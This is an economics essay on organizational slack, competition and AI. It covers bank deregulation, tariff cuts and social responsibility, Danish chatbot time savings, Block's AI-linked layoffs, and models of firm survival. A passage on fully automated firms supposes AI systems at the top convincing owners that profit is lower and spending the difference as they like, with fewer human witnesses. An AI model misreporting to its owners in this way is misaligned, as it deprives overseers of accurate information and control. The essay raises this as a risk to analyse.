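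Black and Strahan concluded that the rent banks shared with their workers had gone mainly to men. Men's wages fell by about 12 percent and women's by only 3 percent, and women's share of management jobs rose. If women at a bank had earned 70 percent as much as men, these wage changes would have raised that figure to about 77 percent. Women's later gains in management make it harder to argue that men simply held the jobs in which banks paid above-market wages.

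An employer who overpays men, or who passes over a better-qualified woman, gives up profit. Discrimination is therefore a non-profit objective by the definition used here, just as free hospital care is. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that competition should make discrimination hard to sustain. Black (1999), in *Competition and Discrimination*, describes a test of this using foreign trade. Imports should have reduced discrimination in concentrated industries but not in already competitive ones, where firms should have had no room to discriminate even without imports. Black compared the two kinds of industry under similar pressure from imports, which removes any effect that trade has on women's wages across all industries. The pay gap between men and women narrowed more in the concentrated industries.

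So slack can protect prejudice as well as charity, and losing it is not always bad. But the people harmed by a bad goal do not necessarily gain when it disappears. Women's pay in the banks also fell, though by less than men's, and the money went to customers or shareholders.

### More competition and more social responsibility

The strongest evidence against the slack argument comes from companies that did more for society when competition increased. In *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Flammer (2015) studied 34 large cuts in US import tariffs from 1992 onward, which on average halved the tariff from 2.6 to 1.3 percent. Although the average drop was only 1.3 percentage points, the affected companies became 38 percent more likely to discuss growing competition in their annual reports, compared with 7 percent for similar companies elsewhere.

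She matched 254 companies in the affected industries with 254 that resembled them in size, profitability, debt and earlier social performance. She then counted the "strengths" that KLD credited to each company, each roughly one program or policy in its favor. In the three years after a cut, the affected companies gained 0.3 to 0.4 more strengths than their matches, an increase of 18 to 23 percent over the average of 1.75 before the cuts. The number of strengths had changed almost identically in the two groups over the previous five years.

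American companies increased their social responsibility when foreign competition grew, which suggests that it is not always a costly extra. Flammer argues that these companies could not match foreign rivals on cost, so they competed through their relations with customers and staff. General Electric's chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, described his company's environmental program in similar terms, saying "it was never about corporate social responsibility". The increase was more than twice as large among companies that sell directly to consumers, who care more about social responsibility than industrial buyers do.

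| Whom the programs serve | Strengths gained after a tariff cut | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.173 | 0.047 |
| Customers | 0.134 | 0.054 |
| Environment | 0.057 | 0.027 |
| Society at large | 0.001 | 0.043 |

More than four-fifths of the gain went to employees and customers, who can leave for a rival. Programs for society at large, which include most charitable giving, did not grow. This is consistent with companies spending to keep employees and customers loyal.

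But the last row also counts against the slack argument, because programs for society at large, the least profitable kind of responsibility, did not shrink either when competition rose. The standard error is too large to rule out a small decline, and a 1.3-point tariff cut is a mild shock compared with what PPOs did to hospitals. The sample may also make the result look a little better than it was, because it includes only companies with KLD ratings both before and after the tariff cut. It would miss a company that imports drove out of business immediately.

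Ding, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, found the same pattern across 1,789 manufacturers in 47 countries between 2002 and 2015. They measured how strictly each country's laws restrict cartels, mergers and abuse of market power. When a country's laws became stricter by one standard deviation, its companies' social responsibility scores rose by about 5 points from an average of 54, or a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was about twice as large in countries where people told pollsters they put the environment, workers' say and human rights ahead of economic growth.

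They also found that stricter laws raised scores by about 10 points among companies with a lot of market power and by about 4 points among companies with little. The companies with the most market power had the most room to do good voluntarily, but they had evidently left a good deal undone until the law reduced that room, so having slack does not mean that managers will use it well. However, companies that were short of money raised their scores less. Better safety equipment costs money now and earns loyalty later, so even responsibility that pays for itself may need some slack to get started.

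The scores draw on more than 100 indicators, many from companies' own reports, and among other things they reward a company for having a responsibility committee and publishing a responsibility report. A company that faces more competition might therefore be partly doing more good and partly describing it better. The law index also stops in 2010, and Ding and colleagues carried its last values forward, so the final five years of data contain no legal changes.

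The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, either. *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?* finds that Chinese companies facing more competition had worse environmental records. It explains that being greener than their rivals mostly did not help them escape competition. A cleaner factory helps a company win sales only if buyers know about it and care enough to pay.

Some of this spending may not have been a non-profit objective in the first place. A program that brings in more than it costs is by definition not one, and more competition gives a company more reason to run it. Competition could therefore increase profitable programs while tighter control by owners cuts unprofitable ones, which would reconcile Flammer's findings with those of Cheng and colleagues, who used ratings from the same firm.

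The slack argument becomes circular if its defenders declare that every good deed that survives competition must have been profitable all along. Flammer's breakdown avoids this because she had reason to expect in advance that programs for employees and customers would be more profitable than programs for strangers, and the first group is the one that grew. For evidence on profit, she cites a review of many studies that found the overall effect of social responsibility on financial performance "positive but small", and her own earlier work on close shareholder votes, in which proposals for more responsibility that narrowly passed raised financial performance. Cheng and colleagues found that votes for more control over managers slowed the growth of responsibility. Both findings can be true, because shareholders presumably vote for the programs they expect to be profitable, while managers left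 to themselves also fund some that are not.

### How far these cases carry over to AI

The goals that shrank in these cases mostly benefited people who could do nothing for the organization in return and had no business to take elsewhere, such as uninsured patients and the recipients of a chief executive's favorite donation. The other goals that shrank served people inside the organization who had some say over the money, such as well-paid male bankers or managers who preferred not to close a plant. Programs for customers and for workers whom rivals also wanted to hire survived, and often grew. Political news falls in between, since some readers valued it but advertisers paid for much of it.

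The cases support the claim that slack sheltered some goals, but they are weaker evidence that the slack came from friction and human inefficiency. Hospitals, newspapers and banks all lost rent they had earned because buyers did not shop around or the law kept rivals out, which fits the part about friction. None of the cases shows that eliminating wasted effort inside an organization ended a goal that the waste had sheltered. The closest is Medicare's fixed payment, which made hospitals cut costs, but free care held up. The foreman's unrecorded hour with his apprentices has no counterpart in these studies, perhaps because researchers cannot measure a goal that nobody records.

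The effect of AI therefore depends on what it is used for. Software that compares hospital prices on behalf of insurers or patients would resemble a PPO, and Gruber's estimates would be a reasonable guide to what might happen to free care. A chatbot that gives away information that a publisher used to sell, or answers a question that used to bring a reader to its pages, would resemble Craigslist. Software that does a hospital's billing for half the price would instead widen the hospital's markup, at least until insurers noticed, and the hospital could spend the difference on uninsured patients. Most of these studies followed organizations as they lost money, so they provide little evidence on how often that would happen. The state tax cuts are the best evidence that some of a windfall goes to other goals.

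Both cases also have features that most industries lack. A 1986 federal law required hospitals to stabilize anyone who came to their emergency rooms, and many hospitals had taken public construction money that obliged them to provide some charity care. These duties may have limited how far they could cut such care. An engineering firm that trains more apprentices than it needs has no such obligation and might cut training further. Newspapers sold their readers' attention to advertisers, so losing the ads changed the value of the news. Few manufacturers depend on advertisers in this way.

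Each study also compares organizations that lost more slack with similar ones that lost less over the same years. This is a good way to isolate a cause, but it cannot show what happens when almost every organization loses slack at once. Gruber noted that the harm to uninsured people in competitive areas depended on whether they could get to hospitals in less competitive ones nearby. He described a public hospital in Northern California whose uninsured patients had more trouble getting care and reported worse health after it closed. If price-comparing software reached every hospital in the state within a few years, such patients would have fewer places to go. Gruber thought that the insured, after years of unknowingly paying for the uninsured through their hospital bills, might then pay for them openly through taxes that support public hospitals.

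## What AI does to slack inside an organization

Hospitals and newspapers lost their slack when customers found a better deal elsewhere. AI might also remove slack from inside an organization, by detecting the foreman's unrecorded hour or by doing his job. This part of the argument is easiest to test within a single organization.

Much of the friction inside organizations comes from the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, to act for her. He has goals of his own and knows more about the work than she does. She can watch him, pay him by results or put up with some loss. Watching costs money, and paying by results works only as well as the measure does. A foreman on piece rates, for example, would probably not teach anyone. Agency slack is the loss that remains because removing it would cost her too much.

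Suppose a foreman's duties take eight hours on a hard day and six on an easy one, and half of all days are hard. Only he can tell which days are which. If his employer gave him enough extra work to fill the easy days, he would fall behind on the hard ones, so she leaves him alone. He has one spare hour a day on average, which he spends training his apprentices. If that hour costs her $40, it isn't worth paying an inspector to find it. But software that identifies the easy days from the machine logs and the order book might cost $2 a day, and she could then fill those days with other work. The apprentices would lose their training, although nobody had decided to end it.

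AI could remove agency slack by making monitoring cheap. An employer could also replace the foreman with a system that won't consider apprentices or argue. Or she could remove the managers between herself and the shop floor, because each of them slightly alters her orders on the way down and the foreman's reports on the way up. These changes affect staff, middle managers, top managers and owners very differently.

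### Staff and the time they save

AI can also increase agency slack. If the foreman gets a tool that saves him an hour of work a day and his employer doesn't know, he has two spare hours instead of one. In INFORMS's *When Does Artificial Intelligence Trigger Employees to “Game the System”?* (2025), Samuele Murtinu describes how this could happen across a whole company. A chief executive who buys an AI system doesn't know whether it should raise a department's output by 20 percent or by 100 percent. The department finds out by using it, and if the answer is 100 percent, it can deliver 20 and use the rest of the gain to make its own work easier.

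Better monitoring might not solve this, because staff can influence the data the software collects. Uber drivers, for example, have coordinated when they log in and out so that the company's algorithm raises fares. Murtinu suggests rewarding departments based on how they perform relative to one another, or letting staff use some of the saved time for training at full pay. He gives no figures on how often departments hide what AI does for them.

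The best data on saved time come from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). The workers were in 11 occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development, in which a chatbot can speed up at least one task. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar people who didn't use chatbots, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

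Users said that chatbots saved them an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours. The average ranged from 0.6 percent for teachers whose schools did not encourage chatbot use to 6.8 percent for marketing staff whose employers did. Only 3 to 7 percent of the gain reached users' pay. In a 40-hour week, that means a user saved about 67 minutes and was paid more by the value of two to five minutes' work, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

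Workers did not keep much of the time as leisure either. In a follow-up with pay records to the end of 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, report that 85 percent of users moved saved time to other job tasks. About 30 percent spent more time on the task that the chatbot had sped up, and fewer than 10 percent took longer breaks or more leisure. Workers may underreport longer breaks, though they were answering the national statistics office, not their employer. Even users who reported large gains earned no more than before, and RFBerlin's summary of the research, also titled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reports that 98 percent of users saw no effect on their earnings.

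Whether these workers lost discretion depends on who chose the other tasks. A teacher who drafts worksheets with a chatbot and spends the time saved on a struggling pupil has more room for a goal of her own. If the head teacher gives her another class, she has less. The Danish figures don't separate these cases. About 8 percent of users took on new tasks in workplaces with no chatbot policy, compared with about 17 percent where employers promoted the tools. Some of the extra work came from the tools themselves. About 35 percent of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also had new work, mostly because their students used chatbots.

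Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, expects managers to fill the time AI saves with more work. In her account, they notice that work comes in faster, ask for more of it, and then treat the new pace as normal. Her article is an opinion piece without data. Murtinu predicts the opposite, because the two make different assumptions about whether managers can see the time saved.

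Employers often probably can't see how their staff use chatbots. About 41 percent of the Danish workers whose employers had done nothing about chatbots had used one at work anyway, presumably on their own initiative. But among workplaces that encourage chatbots, 61 percent provide a company version, and a company that runs the system can see who uses it and for what. Official adoption could therefore take away some of the slack that staff had gained from unofficial use.

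The Danish results have two weaknesses as a guide to the present. Time savings are self-reported, and people can misjudge them badly. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde 2026) cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower with the AI tools of the time while believing they were faster. The survey also dates from late 2024, when workers mostly used chatbots for single tasks. AI agents can now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day, and savings that large are much harder to hide from a manager or absorb quietly.

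Other studies report different effects on pay and jobs. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds that earnings rose in the occupations most exposed to AI, with little effect on unemployment. It also describes payroll research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 6 percent between late 2022 and mid-2025, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew. These findings could be connected, since average earnings in an occupation rise when it employs fewer low-paid beginners.

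Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots, so something other than the firms' own use of AI may have caused it. The decline matters here because foremen train beginners. A firm that stops hiring beginners loses its apprentices, whether or not its software ever identified the hour a foreman spends training them.

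Replacing staff removes more slack than monitoring them. The caseworkers at the job-training center favored the least employable applicants despite the bonuses. A program that ranks applicants by their expected contribution to the bonus would not include this preference unless someone added it. The center's director could do that, but she would have to know about the preference, think it worth the money and defend it to the center's funders.

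Staff can also refuse tasks, or complain until someone changes the plan. AI models refuse some requests too, but those refusals mostly reflect the rules of the company that trained the model. Replacing staff with AI would therefore remove the judgment of people who know the applicants.

The evidence so far shows little loss for staff. Up to the end of 2024, most still had their jobs, hours and pay, and some had a little more time. Their position looks much weaker where the employer owns the tool and can see what it saves, and weakest where the tool can do the whole job.

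### The managers in between

A large organization loses some control at every layer. If each layer carries out 90 percent of what the layer above it wants and uses the rest for its own purposes, 59 percent of the chief executive's intention is left after five layers (0.9⁵) and 73 percent after three. Oliver Williamson used a calculation of this kind in the 1960s to explain why firms do not grow without limit. What looks like loss from the top may include a regional manager's decision to keep a small office open because the town depends on it.

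AI threatens these managers because much of their work consists of collecting reports, summarizing them and assigning tasks. The payments company Block, which cut nearly half its staff in February 2026, plans to use AI for this kind of work. Its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* lists four priorities for the remaining staff, including an "intelligence model" to orchestrate all of the company's operations.

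There is good reason to doubt that AI will quickly clear out the slack in the middle. Mills and Spencer argue in *Efficient Inefficiency* that companies will use much of their AI on tasks that nobody needs. Suppose a department spends four hours a week on a report that no one reads. AI might write it in five minutes, which looks like a large gain, but the company would save more time by dropping the report. It could also end up with ten such reports, since each one takes so little time to produce.

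They explain such tasks by what managers want. Senior managers like having extra staff because it signals status, and they demand paperwork because it gives them control. Junior managers invent work to look indispensable. The people at the top can't examine everything, so they deal with angry shareholders and union disputes and let the junior manager have an extra assistant. Cyert and March thought slack arose in much the same way.

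A senior manager who wants to use AI well has to learn from junior managers which tasks are useless. But junior managers who expect to lose their positions to AI will hide useless tasks, or add new ones to make their departments harder to understand. Mills and Spencer recommend giving junior managers more authority and protecting their jobs, so that they lose nothing by being honest. If they are right, a company that lays off half its managers to find waste gives the remaining managers a reason to hide it.

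They also doubt that competition would force companies to cut useless tasks, since most companies may be loafing like Alchian's runners, and finding those tasks may cost more than tolerating them. The argument draws on older research about organizations, not data from companies that use AI, so it explains how waste could survive but doesn't show how much does.

It also assumes that a person has to look for useless tasks. Senior managers miss them because they can read only so much, but an AI system that reads every report and records who opens it doesn't have that limit. It would find an unread report in an afternoon, though it might not be able to tell a small office that a town depends on from one that is just badly run.

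Reorganization takes time even when nobody resists it. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, only 43 percent of the Danish workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots. Where employers also supplied a company chatbot and training, 93 percent of workers had used a chatbot, more than twice the share where employers did none of these things. Humlum and Vestergaard connect this with the "productivity J-curve", the idea that a major technology brings costs for training and redesign before measurable gains. Computers followed a similar path in the 1980s.

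Middle managers probably have the most to lose in the end, because closer monitoring, replacement and flatter structures all reduce their slack. For now they are the best protected, because they know what their superiors would need to know to replace them.

### Slack that moves to the top

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines the extreme case of these changes, a Google staffed entirely by AI systems as capable as its best people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees and relies on filtered reports. The company could run as many copies of an AI version of him as its computers allowed. The copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. Patel concludes that there would be "no principal-agent problem" in which employees pursue something other than the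 company's profit.

In the earlier calculation, each layer would carry out 100 percent of what the layer above wants, so the number of layers would no longer matter. The foreman's hour, the caseworkers' preference and the small office would all disappear, unless they served the goals of the AI at the top.

Copying one AI to fill every job makes the staff agree with one another, but not necessarily on pursuing profit. If the original has some other goal, so do its 30,000 copies. An AI chief executive trained on quarterly earnings might pursue them at the expense of the company's long-term value, and every department would do the same. In a human company, some engineer or regional manager would probably object. Copying could therefore remove agency slack below the top, but whether it would also remove slack at the top remains open.

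Patel acknowledges this difficulty near the end of the essay. He says the principal-agent problem would get worse between the AI workers running the firm, who would know everything about it, and the shareholders, who would know about as little as they do now. He also says he is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

In the earlier example, the firm's profit rose to 15 after it bought the software. If the people or systems at the top can convince the owners that profit is 12, they can spend the other 3 as they like. This is risky in an ordinary company, because accountants, engineers and secretaries see the money go out and some of them talk. Employees' private goals make the company harder to run, but the employees also act as a check on the chief executive. A chief executive whose staff consists of copies of one system has fewer potential witnesses.

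The owners could respond with AI of their own. A shareholder's system could read every filing and compare it with satellite pictures of the factories. An all-AI firm would also produce a written record of nearly every decision it made, more than any board has had before. If owners can inspect those records, they might know more about their company than today's shareholders do. If they can't, the gap widens, as Patel expects. Much depends on what rights the owners have and whether they use them.

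Where slack does move upward, it supports different goals even if the total doesn't change. A foreman uses his slack to train apprentices, and a caseworker uses hers to help applicants nobody else would choose. Managers sheltered by takeover laws may have raised wages to avoid trouble with their workers, but a chief executive without workers has no such trouble to avoid. She may still give generously, but she will choose the goals, and no one below her will be able to add others.

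### What the owners have collected

The Danish research can't show whether owners gained anything, because Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only through 2022. But wage bills didn't fall at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, so any gain did not come from spending less on staff. Humlum and Vestergaard also mention a 2026 survey of firms by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, which found that many companies had adopted generative AI but few noticed much effect on employment or productivity.

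Block is the clearest case of owners benefiting from a cut that a company attributed to AI. On February 26, 2026, it told shareholders in a letter that it was reducing its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Its head and co-founder, Jack Dorsey, wrote that a much smaller team could do more and better work with the AI tools the company was building. Block also raised its profit forecast in the letter.

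| Block | 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | over 10,000 | just under 6,000 after the cuts |
| Gross profit | $10.36 billion | $12.20 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | $2.08 billion | $3.20 billion |
| Gross profit per employee | about $1 million | about $2 million |

Block kept about 20 cents of each dollar of gross profit as adjusted operating income in 2025. It expected to keep about 61 cents of each dollar of the additional $1.84 billion in gross profit it forecast for 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026) reports that the shares rose more than 23 percent in late trading, and they were still up more than 20 percent before the market opened the next morning (Kurtenbach, 2026). Quarterly earnings beat analysts' expectations by only a cent per share and revenue fell slightly short, so the results alone can't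 account for the jump. Investors evidently expected managers to pass the money on to them instead of spending it on something else.

Block did not need to make this cut to survive, since its gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was 24 percent higher than a year earlier. Dorsey wrote that most companies would make similar changes within a year, and that he would rather act on his own terms than have to react later. He had discretion, and he used it to raise profit. In a further letter in May, Block (2026) reported results above its forecasts and predicted that adjusted earnings per share would grow by 62 percent over the year.

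Block and its critics disagree about how much of this was due to AI. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Critics said Block had hired too many people and was using AI as an excuse. According to Fortune (2026), Block's chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, replied that gross profit per employee had stayed at about $500,000 while the company grew from a few thousand workers to around 13,000. She said it then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach $2 million in 2026.

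The last increase in that series is weak evidence of improvement, because most of it comes from dividing by fewer employees. With 6,000 employees and no growth, Block would still make about $1.7 million for each of them. The earlier increases are better evidence that something had improved, though staff cuts since 2024 would have contributed to them too.

The dispute matters less for the question of slack than it seems to, because in both cases the money moved from payroll to profit. If 4,000 people were doing useful work that AI now does, Block has lowered its minimum cost. If they were surplus, Block has removed a great deal of X-inefficiency, and AI was at least the occasion for removing it. A company can remove surplus staff only once, so in the second case we could infer little from the cuts about how much more AI will save.

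Other companies have also blamed AI for large job cuts. The software company Oracle spent $1.84 billion on restructuring, or about $88,000 for each job it cut, and warned of further reductions (Puri, 2026, *Oracle Signals More AI-Led Layoffs After 21,000 Job Cuts*). Some of the early gain thus went to the people who left. U.S. employers attributed close to 21,000 job cuts to AI in November 2026, and more employers outside the technology industry, including consumer goods companies and insurers, now link cuts to automation (Human Resources Director, 2026, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*).

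Investors no longer reliably reward companies for announcing AI layoffs. CNBC counted 23 large American companies that had tied layoffs to AI, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). By mid-May, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, by about 25 percent on average. Salesforce was down about 32 percent. It kept cutting jobs anyway, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, has said he needs "less heads" (IBTimes UK, *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington*, 2026).

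Thirteen out of 23 is close to chance, and the count doesn't compare the companies with the rest of the market. A company may also cut jobs because its business is already in trouble. So the figures don't show that the layoffs destroyed value, though they do suggest that Block's shareholders were luckier than most and that "owners take the gain" is true of some companies but not yet a general rule.

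Some of the gains have also proved illusory. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* (2026) reports that nearly a third of bosses have rehired for roles they had expected AI to fill, and names Ford, IBM and Commonwealth Bank among the companies that reversed cuts. Rohde's explanation is that AI produces plausible work quickly, so managers conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work. They then cut the people who check the output, remember why things work as they do and train beginners, and the loss shows up only when something breaks.

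Companies that reverse AI layoffs do not restore everything they cut. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that 55 percent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, according to the research firm Forrester. Forrester expects companies to quietly undo half of those layoffs by hiring abroad or at lower wages. A worker rehired into her old job at lower pay has lost the part of her pay that Cyert and March counted as slack, even though AI never managed to do her job.

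## When efficiency tightens selection between firms

Block expected to turn its savings into profit, but that works only if competitors don't use their own savings to undercut its prices. Whether AI leaves a firm with more or less room for goals other than profit therefore depends as much on what AI does for its rivals as on what it does for the firm. Three hypothetical firms show how much the results can differ.

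### What a firm can afford

Let p be the price of a product, and let c be the least that a particular firm can spend to make one unit, including the normal return its investors require. Let f be owner forbearance, here the return per unit that the owners knowingly give up. The firm can afford a goal that costs g per unit as long as

g ≤ p − c + f

If g is larger, the firm loses money or pays its owners less than they will accept, and it eventually shrinks, closes or changes hands. The quantity g includes only the part of a goal's cost that the firm doesn't recover. If an apprentice school also attracts customers or good workers, g is the part of its cost those benefits don't cover.

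Suppose three furniture makers each sell 100 chairs a year at a price of 100, and their costs per chair are 80, 90 and 100. Their owners won't give up any return, so f is 0. The least efficient is the break-even firm, which just covers its costs. Its cost sets the price, because customers want all 300 chairs and nobody will make the last 100 for less. Slack per chair is 20, 10 and 0. The most efficient firm can run an apprentice school that costs 18 per chair, while the break-even firm can't run one unless its owners accept a lower return.

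This only works if something stops the leader from growing. If it could make all 300 chairs at 80 each, it would charge just under 90 and its rivals would close. It would then earn almost 3,000 (almost 10 on each of 300 chairs) instead of 2,000 (20 on each of 100 chairs). In a real trade, the obstacle might be a shortage of skilled joiners or the difficulty of managing a workshop three times the size.

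### One technology, four outcomes

Suppose AI cuts every firm's cost by 30 percent, to 56, 63 and 70. The break-even firm's cost still sets the price, which falls to 70, so slack per chair becomes 14, 7 and 0. Each firm's slack is the same share of the price as before, a fifth in the leader's case, but it is less money per chair. If AI had instead saved every firm the same 30 per chair, slack would not have changed. A percentage cut saves the least efficient firm the most because its costs are the highest. The leader's total slack grows only if it sells at least 143 chairs, up from 100. At 143 chairs it takes in about as much money as before, so it gains slack only if its customers spend more in total on the cheaper chairs.

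A firm's ability to keep a goal other than profit also depends on whether AI makes that goal cheaper. The leader's school cost 1,800 a year, and at unchanged sales the leader's slack falls from 2,000 to 1,400. If AI also cuts the school's cost by 30 percent, to 1,260, the leader can keep it. If experienced joiners still teach every lesson themselves, the school costs 1,800 and the leader needs to sell 129 chairs to pay for it. Goals that consist of people's time are more at risk than goals that need equipment or paperwork.

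A second possibility is that AI narrows the cost gap between firms by giving the weakest one most of what the leader already knew. Costs per chair fall to 56, 57 and 58, the price falls to 58, and slack is 2, 1 and 0. The leader's cost is the same as if every firm had saved 30 percent, but its slack is only a seventh as large because its rivals' costs are now close to its own. It would need to sell ten times as many chairs to keep the total slack it started with. In an industry like this, owner forbearance makes up most of the room left for goals other than profit. If the leader's owners gave up 3 per chair, it could afford a goal that costs 5, with slack covering the other 2.

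The opposite happens if only the leader gains. Its cost per chair falls to 50 while the others stay at 90 and 100. If it keeps its size and the price stays at 100, its slack is 50 per chair. If AI also lets it grow, it can charge just under 90 and take the whole market, with slack of about 40 on each of 300 chairs. The leader could pay for several apprentice schools. The middle firm, which could afford a small one before, would be out of business.

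Finally, the company that supplies the AI may charge for the gain. Suppose a single supplier sells the system that cuts every firm's costs by 30 percent. If it can charge each firm exactly what that firm saves, which is 24, 27 or 30 per chair, the furniture makers' costs return to their original level and the supplier collects 8,100 a year. If it must charge every firm the same fee, the most profitable fee is 24, the most the leader will pay. The break-even firm then saves 6 after paying the fee, so the price of a chair falls to 94. The leader saves nothing and must sell at the lower price, so its slack falls to 14. Most of the gain goes to the supplier, whose managers and owners can decide how to use it.

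| | Cost of each firm | Price | Slack per chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80, 90, 100 | 100 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Every cost falls by 30% | 56, 63, 70 | 70 | 14, 7, 0 |
| AI levels the firms | 56, 57, 58 | 58 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Only the leader gains | 50, 90, 100 | 100 | 50, 10, 0 |
| The leader gains and takes the market | 50, rivals close | just under 90 | about 40 |
| The supplier charges everyone 24 | 80, 87, 94 | 94 | 14, 7, 0 |

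The two cases with the lowest production costs leave very different amounts of slack. When AI levels the firms, the average chair costs 57 and slack almost disappears. When the leader takes the market, every chair costs 50 and total slack is about 12,000 a year, more than in any other case. So we can infer little about how much slack firms will have from how much AI cuts costs. Economists would also want to know the productivity dispersion, which is the gap in output per unit of input between an industry's most and least efficient firms, and whether it is growing or shrinking.

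New firms could also remove the leader's slack. If a newcomer could buy the leader's method and make chairs at 56, the price would soon fall to 56, however far behind the leader's old rivals were. AI might make entry easier, since a newcomer would need fewer staff. If several suppliers sell equally good systems, they will bid down the fee, and the furniture makers will end up close to the case in which every cost falls by 30 percent, but if there is only one good system, its owner has the bargaining power.

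### Do profit maximizers survive?

The condition for affording a goal assumes competition so strict that any firm that overspends fails. Alchian and Friedman thought markets worked roughly this way over time. Later economists built mathematical models to check whether the firms that survive are the ones that maximize profit.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a manager chooses how risky a business to run and how much cash to pay out. Earnings vary by chance, and the firm fails when its cash runs out. Profit means the expected value of all future payouts, with later ones counting for less. To maximize it, the manager lets the cash reserve grow to a certain level and pays out everything above it, because beyond that level a dollar is worth more paid out to the owners than kept in the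 firm. Given enough time, a run of losses will exhaust any reserve of limited size, so a profit-maximizing firm is certain to fail eventually.

A firm that pays out less than it earns on average, and lets the rest pile up, may never fail. If it earns m a year on average, pays out w, starts with a reserve of y, and its yearly earnings have a variance of s, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

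whenever m is greater than w, and zero otherwise. Take a firm that earns 10 a year on average with a standard deviation of 20, so that s is 400, and starts with a reserve of 100. If it pays out 8 a year, it has a 63 percent chance of surviving forever. If it pays out 6, the chance is 86 percent. Dutta and Radner conclude that if new firms behave in sufficiently different ways, almost all of the firms left after a long time will be ones that did not maximize profit.

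This helps apprentices less than it may seem to, because money spent on a school leaves the firm just as a dividend does. A firm that pays its owners 6 and spends 2 on a school has the same 63 percent chance as one that pays its owners 8, and a worse chance than one that pays its owners 6 and saves the 2. So in the model, firms that save have an advantage over both profit maximizers and generous firms. The model also concerns the very long run, and a profit maximizer may do well for a long time first.

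Dutta and Radner's result on investors bears more directly on managers' discretion. They show that whether investors fund only profit maximizers depends on how much firms differ. Suppose the market return on capital is 5 percent. A firm that could return at most 5 percent has to pass on everything it can earn, while a firm that could return 8 percent can promise 5 and use the rest as its manager likes. Only the break-even firm has to maximize profit, as with the furniture makers. But if there are enough equally good firms at the top to absorb all the available capital, investors can insist on 8 percent from everyone, which leaves managers no discretion. Dutta and Radner thought it realistic to assume that firms differ enough to prevent this.

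The main model omits takeovers, though the paper discusses them at the end. A manager who piles up cash makes the firm an attractive target, so the threat of a takeover could limit hoarding without ending it. How much it limits hoarding depends on the cost of a takeover, which the Delaware law and similar laws raised.

In Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), profit maximizers do better. Their model is deterministic. Owners can't borrow, so each firm grows only by reinvesting its own earnings, and firms with higher returns gradually take over from firms with lower ones. Suppose one owner earns 10 percent a year and another earns 6 percent because she pays for a school, and both reinvest the same share of what they take in. Her capital will halve relative to his about every 19 years. Even if she never goes bankrupt, her share of the economy will keep shrinking,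 as Bostrom feared would happen to less competitive kinds of creature.

Nineteen years gives a manager a long time to use her discretion, but the pace depends on how quickly firms recover and reinvest their money. If AI shortened the cycle of investment and sale from a year to a month, with the same returns per cycle, her share would halve in 19 months.

She can also make up for a lower return with patience. In Blume and Easley's model, a firm's growth depends on its return multiplied by the weight its owner gives the future, because patient owners reinvest more. If the man who earns 10 percent reinvests 90 percent of his revenue, his capital shrinks slightly each year, since 1.10 × 0.90 is 0.99. If the woman who earns 6 percent reinvests 95 percent, hers grows, since 1.06 × 0.95 is about 1.007. She will outlast him and keep the school. Her patience is a kind of owner forbearance, because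 she gives up spending money now, so the outcome of competition between firms depends partly on who owns them.

There are two other exceptions. In this model, a firm that is the only maker of something people need can't disappear, however badly its owner runs it, because its price would rise without limit as its output shrank. An inefficient firm can also beat an efficient one. Blume and Easley describe an economy in which people strongly prefer to consume two goods together. Two specialist firms, one for each good, would together be the most efficient producers. But whenever one of them makes too much, the price of its good collapses and it loses the capital it needs for the next round. Because of these repeated swings, less efficient firms that make a more balanced mix of both goods survive instead. In one simulation, a newcomer with an efficient technology and a third of all the capital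 lost everything. If the two specialists merged, the merged firm could balance its output and would drive the others out.

Adding a capital market gives a mixed result. If all investors correctly predict which firms will do best, they never fund the others, and only profit maximizers operate. If investors disagree, some will fund firms that don't maximize profit, and Blume and Easley give examples in which these investors get richer, so the firms keep operating. AI could plausibly make such investors harder to find, for instance by giving every fund manager the same accurate forecast of what a firm's apprentice school will cost shareholders.

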